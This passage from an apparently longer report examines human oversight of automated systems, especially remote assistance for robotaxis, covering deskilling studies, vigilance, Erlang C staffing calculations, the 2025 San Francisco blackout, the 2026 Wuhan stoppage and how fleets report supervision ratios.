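Critics cited by Margondai and colleagues object that two other measures showed no significant decline. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43. Chance could explain this drop, but at about 20% it is similar to the drop in the main result, so it is hardly evidence against that result. The number of advanced adenomas, which matter most, did not change. This is better evidence for the critics, although there were too few advanced adenomas to rule out a modest fall.

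A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without a similar program, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of colonoscopies in the three phases. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between patients, their last figure was not distinguishable from their first.

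Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase, so the trial provides little evidence about each of them. For the experienced doctors, a fall of up to 24% in the odds of finding a growth is within the margin of error. The Polish study estimated a 31% fall for adenomas. The two studies measured different things, but together they make a large loss of skill within months look less likely than the Polish figures alone suggest. An employer still can't rule out a smaller or slower loss without testing people with the program switched off.

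A company may also let its staff's skill decline because preserving it costs money. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* uses illustrative figures to model an organisation that decides how much practice to pay for. With the best automated checker, staff and checker together catch 99.3% of errors, so the organisation stops paying for practice. When that checker first fails, the staff catch only 21.5%. With a weaker checker, the organisation keeps its staff in practice. Staff and checker together then catch 86.8% of errors, and the staff catch 75.0% when the checker first fails.

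### Supervising from a distance

Waymo's one-way signal delay is 150 milliseconds for its American assistants and 250 for those overseas. At 30 miles an hour, a car travels 13 feet during a signal's round trip to an American assistant and 22 feet during one to an overseas assistant. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey also collected figures from other companies. Motional's signals took 300 milliseconds to reach the assistant and 80 to return. Zoox reported a worst case of 333 milliseconds, and May Mobility a worst case of 500. The senator's staff found no research or federal standard that sets a safe limit on delay for remote assistance.

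A supervisor takes much longer to understand a scene than the system takes to transmit it. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated clips of traffic lasting one to 20 seconds, then asked them to reconstruct where the other cars were. Accuracy improved with clip length up to seven to 12 seconds, but judgements of the other cars' relative speeds were still improving at 20 seconds.

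A car at 30 miles an hour travels more than 300 feet in seven seconds. Moving Waymo's overseas assistants to America would cut that distance by about nine feet. Assistants can rewind the video and see what the car's sensors have detected, so they may need less time than the volunteers did, but they may need more if they have to study several views. Once a car has stopped, though, getting the answer right matters more than answering quickly.

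### Errors that supervisors add

An assistant with enough time can still make things worse, as in the school bus case in Austin. The Waymo had stopped correctly on its own. Four other cars passed the bus before the assistant gave the wrong answer, and the Waymo then drove past too.

Markey's office asked whether a slow connection had given the assistant outdated information. A delay of a fraction of a second seems an unlikely explanation, because so much happened between the car's stop and the reply. The NTSB has not determined the cause. But without the assistant's answer, nothing would have led the car to override its correct decision to stop.

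The expected-loss test should therefore subtract the errors that supervisors introduce:

net benefit per machine-hour = (e × c × L) − (m × L)

m is the number of serious errors that supervisors add per machine-hour, assuming these do as much damage on average as the machine's own. In the earlier fleet, each car asked for help once every two hours. If one reply in 5,000 led to a serious error, the assistants would add one such error every 10,000 machine-hours, which equals the rate of the cars' own silent errors. Most wrong replies probably do no damage, but a fleet that frequently asks for help needs extremely accurate replies, particularly when an assistant tells a cautious machine to proceed.

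### Remedies and the labour they add

Mackworth found that a half-hour break, or even a telephone call, could reduce or eliminate the decline in attention. In another experiment described by Klein and Feltmate, 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced missed signals and slow reactions. Having a colleague cover those interruptions would add about a tenth to the labour. Alternating half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest would double the labour, from about five employees per post to about ten, unless the company had other useful work for people between watches.

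After the Tempe crash, Uber cut the maximum time in the driver's seat from ten hours a shift to four, with a compulsory break after two. This should reduce fatigue, but each two-hour stretch is still much longer than the half hour in which attention usually falls. The company also installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends the supervisor a report. Somebody has to review those reports, but one reviewer can cover many cars. The camera can detect that a driver is looking at a phone, but not that a driver looking at the road has stopped paying attention.

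Planted test errors are cheaper still, and they let a company measure the catch rate directly. Airports already do something similar when they insert fictitious weapons into X-ray images of luggage. About 100 planted errors are enough to estimate a catch rate to within ten percentage points. Planting errors also makes errors more frequent, by a factor of about 1,250 if a supervisor's real errors come once in 10,000 hours and the company plants one per eight-hour shift. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several studies in which people trained with frequent signals later did better than people trained with rare ones, even when signals became rare for both groups.

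The main difficulty with planting errors is making them realistic. A company can hide a wrong figure in a report or add an old scan with a known tumour to a radiologist's list, as Evans and colleagues did. It can't safely make a car swerve at pedestrians to see whether the supervisor reacts, so it would need a simulator or a closed track, where people know they are being tested. If supervisors learn to recognise planted errors, their scores will rise even if they get no better at catching real ones.

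Practice takes extra paid time. American nuclear regulators require a reactor operator to work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts a quarter to stay active, and to pass an annual operating test. Those shifts are usually part of the operator's normal work, but if a robotaxi company made each assistant practise away from live requests for 56 hours a quarter, practice would take about an eighth of their working time. The company would then need about 6.2 employees per post instead of the 5.4 estimated earlier.

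The evidence that practice helps is reasonable but indirect. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* reports that among 126 airline pilots, recent flying predicted performance on a manual approach better than total experience did. However, pilots who fly more may differ in other ways, and the study measured how well pilots handled the aircraft, not how well they diagnosed failures. Practice at diagnosing failures probably has to include simulated ones, since few occur in ordinary shifts.

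A second person can catch errors the first one misses, but doubles the labour. If each independently catches half the errors, together they catch 75%. With one machine and expected losses of $50 an hour, the first person saves $25 an hour and the second saves another $12.50, while each is paid $40. The second person saves even less if both find the same errors hard to see, or if each relies on the other. Uber nevertheless went back to two people per car after the crash, and gave the driver no duties except watching and taking over.

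Second opinions add much less work when a company reserves them for dangerous answers. Waymo could, for example, require two assistants to agree before a car passes a possible school bus. If such questions made up one request in 20 and the second assistant took as long as the first, total handling time would rise by 5%. If the assistants disagreed, the car would wait, which is usually safer beside a school bus than passing.

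### Comparing two catch rates

Suppose a company's supervisors catch 80% of the errors in a test full of staged ones, but only 30% of those occasionally planted in ordinary shifts. Both figures are invented, and the gap is wider than the one Evans and colleagues found among radiologists. The table shows how many machines each supervisor must watch to be worth employing, with the same $500,000 loss per error and $40 wage cost as before.

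| Machine's error rate | Minimum machines at an 80% catch rate | Minimum machines at a 30% catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| One in 10,000 hours | 1 | 2.7 |
| One in a million hours | 100 | 267 |

At the higher error rate, a supervisor for every machine just pays for itself if the catch rate from the test is right. If the rate from ordinary shifts is right, that supervisor saves $15 an hour but still loses the company $25 an hour. Neither rate is high enough to meet the limit used earlier of one uncorrected serious error in 100,000 hours, which requires supervisors to catch 90% of errors. The radiologists caught only 88% of cancers even when half the mammograms they read showed cancer.

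The two changes may also happen together. If engineers make the machine a hundred times safer, and the rarity of its errors lowers the catch rate from 80% to 30%, the minimum rises from one machine per supervisor to 267 instead of 100. Watching that many machines would probably lower the catch rate further, so the company needs to measure the catch rate at the supervision ratio it plans to use.

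## Calculating how many people a shared remote team needs

A remote team that answers requests needs enough people for one of them to be free when a car asks for help. If 100 cars each send one request an hour, and each request takes three minutes of a supervisor's time, five supervisors are busy on average (100 × 3/60 = 5). Having only five on duty would still be too few, because requests arrive irregularly. Idle time in a quiet spell can't be used to answer later requests, so the queue would tend to grow.

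Telephone companies had the same problem a century ago. In 1917 the Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang published a formula for the chance that a caller has to wait, and many call centres still use it to set their staffing. Goodall applied it to automated cars. The procedure has five steps:

1. Measure how often the cars ask for help, and how long each request occupies a supervisor.
2. Multiply the two to get the load.
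3. Choose the largest acceptable chance that a request has to wait.
4. Use the formula to find the smallest number of posts that keeps the chance below that limit.
5. Repeat this for every shift, using its busiest hour, and convert posts into employees.

Mistakes in the first step carry through to the rest. Suppose 95 requests in 100 take one minute and the other five take 41 minutes each, perhaps because a car is trapped behind a police cordon. The average is three minutes, but a manager who timed a few typical requests would estimate one minute. The load would appear to be 1.7 instead of 5, and six posts would seem enough to keep the chance of waiting below 1%. With six posts, nearly 60% of requests would actually wait.

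### The Erlang C formula

The formula, which engineers call Erlang C, is

P = W / (S + W)

S = 1 + a + a²/2! + a³/3! + … + aᵐ⁻¹/(m − 1)!

W = (aᵐ/m!) × m/(m − a)

- P is the chance that a request has to wait.
- a is the load.
- m is the number of posts, which must be greater than a.
- An exclamation mark means multiplying a whole number by every smaller one, so 4! is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24.

Each term in S is proportional to how often exactly a given number of supervisors, from 0 to m − 1, are busy. W covers the times when all m are busy. P is therefore the share of the time when no supervisor is free to take a new request.

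For the 100 cars, with 12 posts, S is about 147.60 and W is about 0.87, so P is 0.59%. With 11 posts, P is 1.5%, so a company that wants fewer than one request in 100 to wait needs 12. The requests that wait do so for an average of 3/(12 − 5) minutes, or 26 seconds. If all the cars ran day and night, about 14 of their 2,400 daily requests would wait.

A fleet of 1,000 similar cars has a load of 50 and needs 68 posts to meet the same limit. Ten separate fleets of 100 would need 120 posts in total. At the 5.4 employees per post estimated earlier, sharing one team reduces the payroll from about 650 people to about 370. Sharing saves staff because some cars' busy moments coincide with other cars' quiet ones. A team for 100 cars needs seven more posts than its load, and a team for 1,000 cars needs 18 more, so the reserve grows much more slowly than the fleet.

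| Cars | Load | Posts if fewer than 1 request in 100 waits | Posts if fewer than 1 in 10,000 waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 12 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 68 | 79 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 555 | 587 |

Making the limit a hundred times stricter adds a third to the smallest team but only 6% to the largest. Very small fleets need the most supervisors per car. If a company starts in a new city with 20 cars and gives them their own team, the load is 1 and the team needs five posts to meet the looser limit. That is one supervisor on duty for every four cars, compared with one for every 18 in the fleet of 10,000.

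Larger teams also have less time to rest. Supervisors in the 12-post team are busy 42% of the time, and those in the 555-post team 90%. If people make more mistakes when they go straight from one request to the next, pooling saves less than it appears to, and a company should limit both waiting times and how busy its staff are.

Erlang C assumes that a car can wait in a queue, which isn't true of a car about to merge onto a freeway. Hickert and colleagues therefore simulated Californian merges using a related formula for requests that must be answered immediately or not at all. It gives the share of merges that go unsupervised because every supervisor is busy. Here too, pooling neighbouring counties reduced the number of supervisors needed.

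### Choosing an acceptable chance of waiting

A common target for call centres is to answer 80% of calls within 20 seconds. Eight posts would meet that target for the 100 cars. That standard could be good enough when a passenger in a parked car wants to know why it has stopped, but not when a car is blocking a fire station.

Goodall based a stricter target on how often human drivers become incapacitated. Airline pilots have a medical event that stops them from doing their job about once in 4.3 million hours. A car that asks for help and gets no immediate answer has, in effect, lost its driver, so Goodall required this to happen no more often:

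request rate × chance of waiting ≤ 1 in 4.3 million hours

If a car requests help once every 397 hours, about one request in 11,000 can be allowed to wait for someone to become free, but if it requests help every hour, only one in 4.3 million can.

This way of setting the limit is sensible if a car needs an immediate answer, but too strict if the car can stop safely. A car waiting 26 seconds at the kerb is less serious than a pilot collapsing. A company whose cars can nearly always pull off the road could choose the number of posts by comparing the cost of another supervisor with the cost of the delays that supervisor would prevent. It would still need a stricter limit for cars that stop in a traffic lane.

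### Goodall's estimate for all American driving

Goodall asked how many remote operators the United States would need if every vehicle drove itself and requested help when necessary. He estimated from travel surveys that 25.3 million vehicles are on the road in the busiest hour of the day shift and 17.7 million in the busiest hour of the night shift. He calculated the number of posts needed on each shift, added the two together and doubled the total, because operators on 12-hour shifts would work four days and then have four off.

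| Average hours between requests | Operators at 1 minute per request | Operators at 5 minutes | Operators at 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.45 million | 7.19 million | 14.4 million |
| 10 | 147,000 | 724,000 | 1.44 million |
| 397 | 4,074 | 19,072 | 37,538 |
| 10,000 | 220 | 878 | 1,658 |

With one five-minute request per hour of driving, the country would need about 7.2 million operators, more than its 4.4 million professional drivers. The operators would also support private cars, so the two figures are not quite comparable. With one request per 397 hours, 19,072 operators would be enough. At this scale, staffing is almost proportional to load, so making requests 397 times rarer reduces the staff by a factor of 377.

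The waiting target has little effect on the size of a team that serves millions of cars. When each car made a five-minute request every 397 hours, tightening the target from one failure in 100 hours of driving to one in a billion hours increased the number of operators by only 6.3%. The loosest target hardly restricts anything, since a car that asks once in 397 hours can't go unanswered more often than that, so the 6.3% covers the change from almost no guarantee to an extremely strict one. The effect is larger for a company with 100 cars. In the earlier table, a much smaller tightening increased its team from 12 posts to 16.

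Goodall had no data on how often cars asked for remote help, so he based the request rates on historical reports that companies filed in California on how often their test cars stopped driving themselves. The figure of 397 hours comes from Waymo's 2018 report, converted from distance using the average speed of American traffic. Some of the reported events happened because a test driver chose to take over, and a car without a driver might ask for help in many situations where a test driver would have let it continue.

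Cruise's figures suggest how misleading the substitute can be. Its 2018 reports implied one event every 185 hours. When its cars later carried passengers in San Francisco, they triggered a remote intervention every 2.5 to 5 miles on average, according to the Hickert study of merges. At 14 miles an hour, roughly the average on the city's main roads, that is one every 11 to 22 minutes, or 500 to 1,000 times as often as the 2018 reports implied. Many of these interventions were probably much shorter than five minutes, so the workload would have risen by less. Still, Cruise's cars belong above the top row of the table, where the saving in labour is in doubt.

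Goodall's estimate for Uber also depends heavily on how often vehicles request help. The company had 3.9 million drivers, many of them part-time, and could have replaced them with 208 full-time operators if each vehicle made one five-minute request every 397 hours. At one request an hour, it would have needed 47,840. Both figures assume that demand is the same at every hour of the day and that one team can serve the whole world, so a real company would need more operators.

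### How many machines one person can handle

Erlang C assumes that each supervisor deals with one request at a time. Researchers who study people controlling groups of robots have asked whether one person can do better by switching between them. Hickert and colleagues describe "fan-out" as the number of robots that a person can effectively control. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, two American computer scientists, proposed measuring it in 2003, and the usual form of the formula is

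fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to get it going again. If each car drives for 57 minutes and then needs three minutes of help, one person can handle 57/3 + 1 = 20 cars, a number called the fan-out. By this measure, five people could run 100 cars.

Fan-out gives 20 cars for each post, or five posts for the fleet of 100. That only equals the load, which is too few because the formula assumes that a person finishes with one car just as the next one needs attention, with no idle time and no queue. The fleet of 100 had 8.3 cars for each post, the fleet of 1,000 had 14.7 and the fleet of 10,000 had 18, so even a very large team only approaches 20. Fan-out is therefore an upper limit on the supervision ratio. It also leaves out the time people need to work out what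 is going on each time they switch to a different car.

Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ROADS*, tested switching directly. They asked 23 people with no experience of remote operation to guide simulated cars through roadworks. One to four cars needed help at the same time, and the participant had two minutes to get all of them through. Participants could guide only one car at a time but keep a second in view. The cars controlled their own speed and avoided collisions.

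Participants could choose from paths that the car suggested, click a series of points for it to follow, or draw a path with the mouse. If they did not zoom out, getting one car through took at least three inputs with suggested paths, seven with points and ten with drawing. In fan-out terms, a suggested path gives the car a longer neglect time, because it can drive further before it needs another instruction.

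As the number of cars rose, participants missed more requests and left cars unattended for longer. The increase was smallest with suggested paths and largest with drawing, especially with four cars. The cars also strayed 17% further from the middle of their lanes with two cars than with one, and 34% further with three. On a 20-point scale, participants rated their workload at 5.5 with one car and 9.5 with four.

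Colley and colleagues suggest that one to three cars at once may be workable, and perhaps two is best, because satisfaction was highest there. But they treat high satisfaction scores as good in one place and bad in another, so this is weak evidence for two. The evidence for an upper limit near three is better, but it comes from alert people, in their twenties on average, who worked in short bursts on one kind of problem with no video delay.

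The limit of three applies only to cars that need help at the same moment, so a supervisor can have more than three in service. But a short-staffed team can't compensate by having everyone take four requests at once. If switching between two requests lengthens each from three minutes to four, a supervisor who handles them together finishes both in four minutes instead of six. Badly designed controls could eliminate that gain.

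### When many cars ask at once

All the staffing figures so far assume that cars request help independently of one another. But a power cut, a storm or a software fault can make hundreds of cars request help for the same reason, and pooling makes the team more vulnerable to such surges. The 12-post team for 100 cars could cope with a doubling of requests, though 45% of them would have to wait. The 68-post team for 1,000 cars would fall steadily behind if requests rose by more than 36%, because pooling had removed most of its spare capacity.

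The San Francisco power cut of December 20, 2025, was such an event. A substation fire cut power to about 30% of the city and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* attributes the backlog described earlier to a "concentrated spike" in these requests, on a day when the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals.

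Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) reports that at 5:46 that evening Daniel Lurie, the mayor, texted Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Lurie kept texting about other cars for three hours. Waymo eventually suspended the service and told its cars to pull over and park, so it could return them to its depots in waves.

City officials presented their findings at a hearing in March 2026. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, at least three cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that caused the blackout. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. The surge also slowed Waymo's hotline for police and firefighters, and the city once waited almost an hour for a response.

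SFCTA says that more than 1,500 Waymos stalled. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) puts the company's fleet in the city at only about 1,000, so SFCTA's figure may count some cars more than once. SFMTA and the city's emergency services relied partly on Waymo's own data on "stoppage events" in their evidence to the state regulator. At the hearing, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many assistants it had for each car. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company had told the regulator in January that stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances".

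The total amount of work may not have been the main difficulty. One-minute confirmations for all 7,000 crossings would have taken 117 hours. The roughly 70 assistants Waymo has since said it keeps on duty could do that in less than two hours if they had nothing else to do. Either the requests came very close together, many took far longer than a minute, or the team handled them in a poor order. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software.

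In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a legal scholar who specialises in automated driving, suggests how answering requests in a poor order could make matters worse. Smith had seen other companies struggle to sort and assign requests when they had too many. In San Francisco, some robotaxis were also blocking others. An assistant who answers the car at the back of a line can't get it moving until someone frees the car at the front, and a stopped car can cause the cars behind it to ask for help too. Erlang C assumes that waiting requests don't create new ones.

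Smith also said the outage might have cut the cars' wireless connections, and Axios reported that it knocked out mobile networks. A car without a signal can't reach an assistant, however many are on duty. Waymo mentions only the backlog in its account, and the public evidence doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

### How a backlog grows

Suppose a blackout makes each car in the 1,000-car fleet ask for help after every ten minutes of driving, instead of about once an hour. Each request still takes three minutes, and 68 supervisors are on duty. They can answer 68/3, or about 23, requests a minute, which is enough to keep 227 cars driving. Another 68 cars are getting help. The remaining 705 are in the queue, so a typical car drives for ten minutes and then waits 31 minutes for a supervisor.

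The queue would reach about 400 cars in the first ten minutes, and the team would need roughly an hour to clear it after the power came back. Short, simple questions would help as much in an emergency as a team six times the size. If each confirmation took 30 seconds instead of three minutes, the load would be 50, as on an ordinary day, and the same team would cope.

Goodall's 2020 study included a much milder emergency, a sudden evacuation that put an extra million automated cars on the road in the busiest hour. At night, 57% of requests had to wait, but the average wait was only eight seconds. By day, 16% had to wait, and the average was less than a second. These results are less reassuring than they look because the study assumed that each car would still need help only once in 397 hours. The extra million cars therefore increased the night-time load by only about 6%, in line with the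 increase in traffic.

People fleeing a disaster are likely to meet closed roads, failed signals and police directing traffic by hand, so their cars would request help much more often. If each of the extra million cars sent one five-minute request an hour, those requests alone would keep 83,000 operators busy. Goodall's whole national workforce was 19,072 operators, most of whom would be off shift.

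Four years later, Goodall's *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) considered a case in which every car in a city needs help at once. About 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston at a typical moment. If a lockdown left all of them needing a remote driver, there would be almost eight vehicles for each of the same 19,072 operators.

*Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2020) presents a model in which requests can arrive in batches. The model was motivated by a system in which a car that predicts difficulty simulates many possible versions of the next few moments and sends each one to a different person, so that it has a response ready for whichever version occurs. The car might also send the same version to several people to catch mistakes, so one car could briefly occupy many operators.

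In this model, the number of unfinished tasks behaves like the water level behind a dam. It jumps when a batch of tasks arrives and falls as people complete them. The company needs enough staff that the number of unfinished tasks is unlikely to exceed their capacity. When requests are independent, a bigger fleet's load varies less relative to its size, which is why pooling works. In this model, however, the batches grow with the team, so the load stays just as uneven, and a team twice the size facing batches twice as large is no less likely to be overloaded.

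The same mathematics applies if the batch is a group of cars at one blocked junction, and the paper gives disasters as another use. In the 1,000-car fleet, 18 of the 68 supervisors are free on average, so if 20 cars ask for help at once, some will usually have to wait. If all requests came in groups of 20, with the same total load, the number of busy supervisors would vary about three times as widely. The company would need well over 100 supervisors on duty to keep the chance of waiting below 1%.

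Daw and colleagues still conclude that remote teams need far fewer people than a safety driver in every car. That is plausible even with large batches, because a car with its own driver uses one person all the time. But the saving depends on the size of the batches, and a company that has never been through a citywide blackout has to guess how large they could be.

### Fleet-wide stoppages in 2026

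On the evening of March 31, 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. The police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters (2026). FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) describes one passenger who was told on screen that staff would arrive in five minutes. After ten minutes nobody had come, so the passenger pressed the emergency button, reached an employee who blamed a network fault, and got out. The same article says that the service partly resumed in August, in outlying districts, and that Baidu had not published the specific cause.

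*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, attributes the stoppage to the cars losing their connection to Baidu's computers, which made them stop where they were. It also reports several rear-end collisions and a passenger stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours. If this explanation of the cause is right, extra remote assistants would not have helped in Wuhan, because they could not have contacted the cars. In the San Francisco stoppage, Waymo's assistants could reach at least some of the cars but had too many requests.

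On July 4, more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks and blocked it for hours, KQED reports. Some had flat batteries and tow trucks could not reach them, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Cars that need a field crew wait in a separate queue, which moves much more slowly than the remote team's. If a crew needs 40 minutes to recover a car, 30 cars take 20 crew-hours, so ten crews would need two hours even if they could all start at once.

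### Reserve staff, fewer confirmations or an orderly stop

Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former adviser to the American road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require companies to have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Keeping the backup permanently on duty would be expensive. In the blackout example, the load rises from 50 to 300, and answering 99% of requests immediately would take about 340 posts. Filling those posts would require more than 1,800 employees for 1,000 cars, compared with about 370 for ordinary days.

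A company could put people on call instead, but in that example anyone who needed ten minutes to log in would find about 400 cars already waiting. Sharing a team among cities is cheaper, as long as problems stay within one city. If the 1,000 cars were spread evenly over ten cities and only one lost power, the load would rise to 75, which is still too much for 68 posts, but fewer than 100 would be enough. Until the extra people arrived, the team would have to decide which cars to help first, or a blackout in one city would delay cars in the other nine. Waymo told the San Francisco hearing that it had created a triage system for this kind of decision.

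Waymo's main remedy is to have its cars send fewer confirmation requests, which it introduced as a precaution when its fleet was small. In a regional outage it can now send instructions to every car, so that those at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", Waymo product manager Chinmay Jain said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. This costs almost nothing per car and prevents the surge in requests.

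Dropping the confirmation requests also removes a check. If one confirmation in 1,000 used to stop a car from making a serious mistake, crossing 7,000 signals without any would lead to about seven such mistakes. If assistants almost always confirmed the car's choice, the requests mostly caused delay. Waymo almost certainly has records of how often its assistants disagreed, and regulators should ask for them before accepting that the confirmations are unnecessary. A compromise would be to drop routine requests during an outage but keep those made when a car's software has unusually low confidence, for example because a police officer is directing traffic.

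An orderly stop reduces the fleet to a size that the team can support. In the blackout example, each driving car adds 0.3 to the load, so 68 supervisors can give about 165 cars the usual standard of service. The other 835 should finish their trips if they can, and park. The order has to go out while the streets are still clear enough for cars to reach a parking space. Waymo gave such an order in December, but only after its cars had blocked junctions.

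The cars must also be able to park without help, which they failed to do in the Wuhan stoppage. China has drafted a mandatory standard that would require automated cars to respond sensibly on their own when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails. Smith has argued for years that the industry's definition of a minimal risk condition should set a minimum standard, because a car that simply stops in a busy lane, where a human driver would not, should hardly count as Level 4.

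Stopping the fleet suits a city that wants residents to stay home, as San Francisco did that night. In an evacuation, it would strand people who depend on robotaxis unless the city had other transport for them. To avoid this, the company would need to arrange, before the emergency, for reserve staff or cars that could manage with much less help.

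## Reading the supervision ratios that fleets report

Outsiders seldom see a fleet's request rate or handling time. They usually have to rely on a supervision ratio, which for a single fleet can vary more than tenfold depending on what the company counts.

In November 2023, soon after Cruise took its driverless cars off the road, it told CNBC that it had used roughly one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. The New York Times reported the same month that Cruise had about 1.5 operations workers per car. Both figures could be right, because the first covers only remote assistants and the second covers the whole operations staff. But for 20 cars, a reader would infer one or two workers from the first figure and 30 from the second.

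Four questions help in checking a published ratio:

- Does the number of vehicles include those that are parked, charging or under repair?
- Does the number of people cover those on duty at one moment, or everyone on the payroll?
- Which jobs does it leave out? Roadside crews, depot workers and customer service staff may all be missing.
- Does the ratio describe an ordinary hour, the busiest hour, or what one person could handle in theory?

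### Waymo's February 2026 figures

On February 17, 2026, Waymo published the most detailed figures available for a large robotaxi fleet. About 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any given time. The company had 3,000 vehicles, which drove more than four million miles and gave more than 400,000 rides a week. Some simple arithmetic follows from this:

- 3,000 / 70 = 43 vehicles per agent on duty
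- 70 × 168 hours = 11,760 agent-hours a week
- 4,000,000 / 11,760 = 340 miles per agent-hour
- 11,760 × 60 / 400,000 = 1.8 minutes of agent time per ride

The miles and the minutes are more informative than the ratio of 43 vehicles per agent, because that ratio includes cars parked in depots, which need no help. Four million miles a week is about 190 miles a day for each car, which takes about 10 to 14 hours at an average of 14 to 20 miles an hour. At a typical moment, then, between 1,200 and 1,700 of the 3,000 cars would be moving, or 17 to 24 per agent.

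At the earlier estimate of 5.4 employees per post, Waymo would need about 380 agents on its payroll to keep 70 on duty.

| What the ratio counts | Cars per agent |
|---|---|
| All cars, agents on duty | 43 |
| Moving cars, agents on duty | 17 to 24 |
| All cars, agents employed | 8 |
| Moving cars, agents employed | 3 to 5 |

A growing company also employs people who can't yet work alone. According to Wong, new operators at Pony.ai usually spend about six months under one-on-one supervision. During that time, two people may be on duty doing one person's work.

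Waymo said in its letter to Markey that its agents need separate certification for each type of request, and that only a senior team in the United States handles collisions and other complex events. About half the agents work in the Philippines. If the same is true of the agents on duty, there are at least 86 cars for each person who could deal with a crash, and more if some of the American agents aren't on the senior team.

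The letter also lists workers who are not among the 70, including mechanics, electricians, security guards, test drivers and the people who prepare cars for passengers. Waymo describes its agents as a "relatively small portion" of the staff supporting the fleet. Reist (2026), in *Cleaning Up Poop*, interviewed a depot worker whose job includes cleaning up faeces. As an illustration, if Waymo had 1,000 workers outside the 70, it would have about two cars for each person supporting them. Taxi companies also need some of these workers to clean and repair their cars, so a fair comparison would count them on both sides.

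Waymo's fleet has grown since February, reaching roughly 4,000 cars in October according to Stumpf (2026), *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. Waymo does not appear to have published a newer count of agents. Dividing October's cars by February's agents gives 57 cars per agent on duty, which is right only if the number on duty didn't change in those eight months. The number of cars is also approximate, because Waymo keeps its exact fleet size and the number of vehicles in service private (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*). At February's ratio, the planned 20,000 cars would need about 470 agents on duty and 2,500 on the payroll.

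California's regulator publishes better data on what the cars do. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in the state in September and drove nearly half its miles without a passenger. If the whole fleet drove the same share of its miles empty in February, each agent-hour supported only about 170 miles with a passenger on board. Taxis also drive empty between fares, so a comparison should include empty miles for both or for neither.

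### How often the cars ask for help

The 1.8 minutes of agent time per ride, or about 10.6 seconds per mile, includes time spent waiting for requests. Waymo doesn't publish how much of a shift agents spend waiting. If they were busy half the time, they would be giving 5.3 seconds of help per mile, which could mean a ten-second request every two miles or a two-minute request every 23 miles. The cars could be making many more requests than this, because they resolve most of them before an agent answers.

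On February 3, 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their vehicles used remote assistance, per mile or per trip, and how often the person's input changed what the vehicle planned to do. After receiving their replies in February and March, his office reported that every company refused to disclose the frequency of remote assistance. None gave a supervision ratio either, and only Waymo said how many assistants it had.

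Waymo has detailed records of requests by city and time of day, which it uses to plan staffing, but in its reply it called them trade secrets that would reveal its engineering progress and expansion plans to competitors. It also argued that the raw number is not a useful measure of its software, partly because its cars sometimes ask for advice even when they could confidently proceed. May Mobility objected that its rate keeps changing and that companies measure requests differently, so comparisons could mislead. Nuro cited security, privacy and confidentiality.

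Tesla skipped the question and referred to trade secrets at the end of its letter. Interiano wrote only that the frequency "varies" and that Aurora has procedures to support its trucks whenever they send a request. Zoox did not address the question.

Motional came closest to an answer. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by early 2026. If the number of other interactions stayed the same, the total fell by about 89%. If the total stayed the same, other interactions increased more than ninefold. In its letter, Motional attributes the change to cars that are better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles, which makes a fall in the total more likely, but the percentages aren't enough to calculate its size.

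May Mobility is right that request counts are hard to compare. A company whose cars ask for confirmation out of caution would look worse than one whose cars continue without asking. The companies could avoid much of this problem by reporting minutes of human attention per 1,000 miles, which doesn't depend on what counts as a request. Waymo's February figures imply no more than about 176 minutes per 1,000 miles for its own cars.

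Confidentiality explains why a company would keep the rate at which its cars request help out of a public letter, but it is a weaker reason to withhold the rate from a regulator who can protect trade secrets. Waymo noted that the letter carried no legal assurance of protection, and Aurora offered to brief the senator's staff privately. Markey's office wants the public to have the figures because it considers them evidence of how autonomous the cars are. They would be useful evidence, although a car that makes errors without requesting help can also have a low request rate.

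### Ratios at other companies

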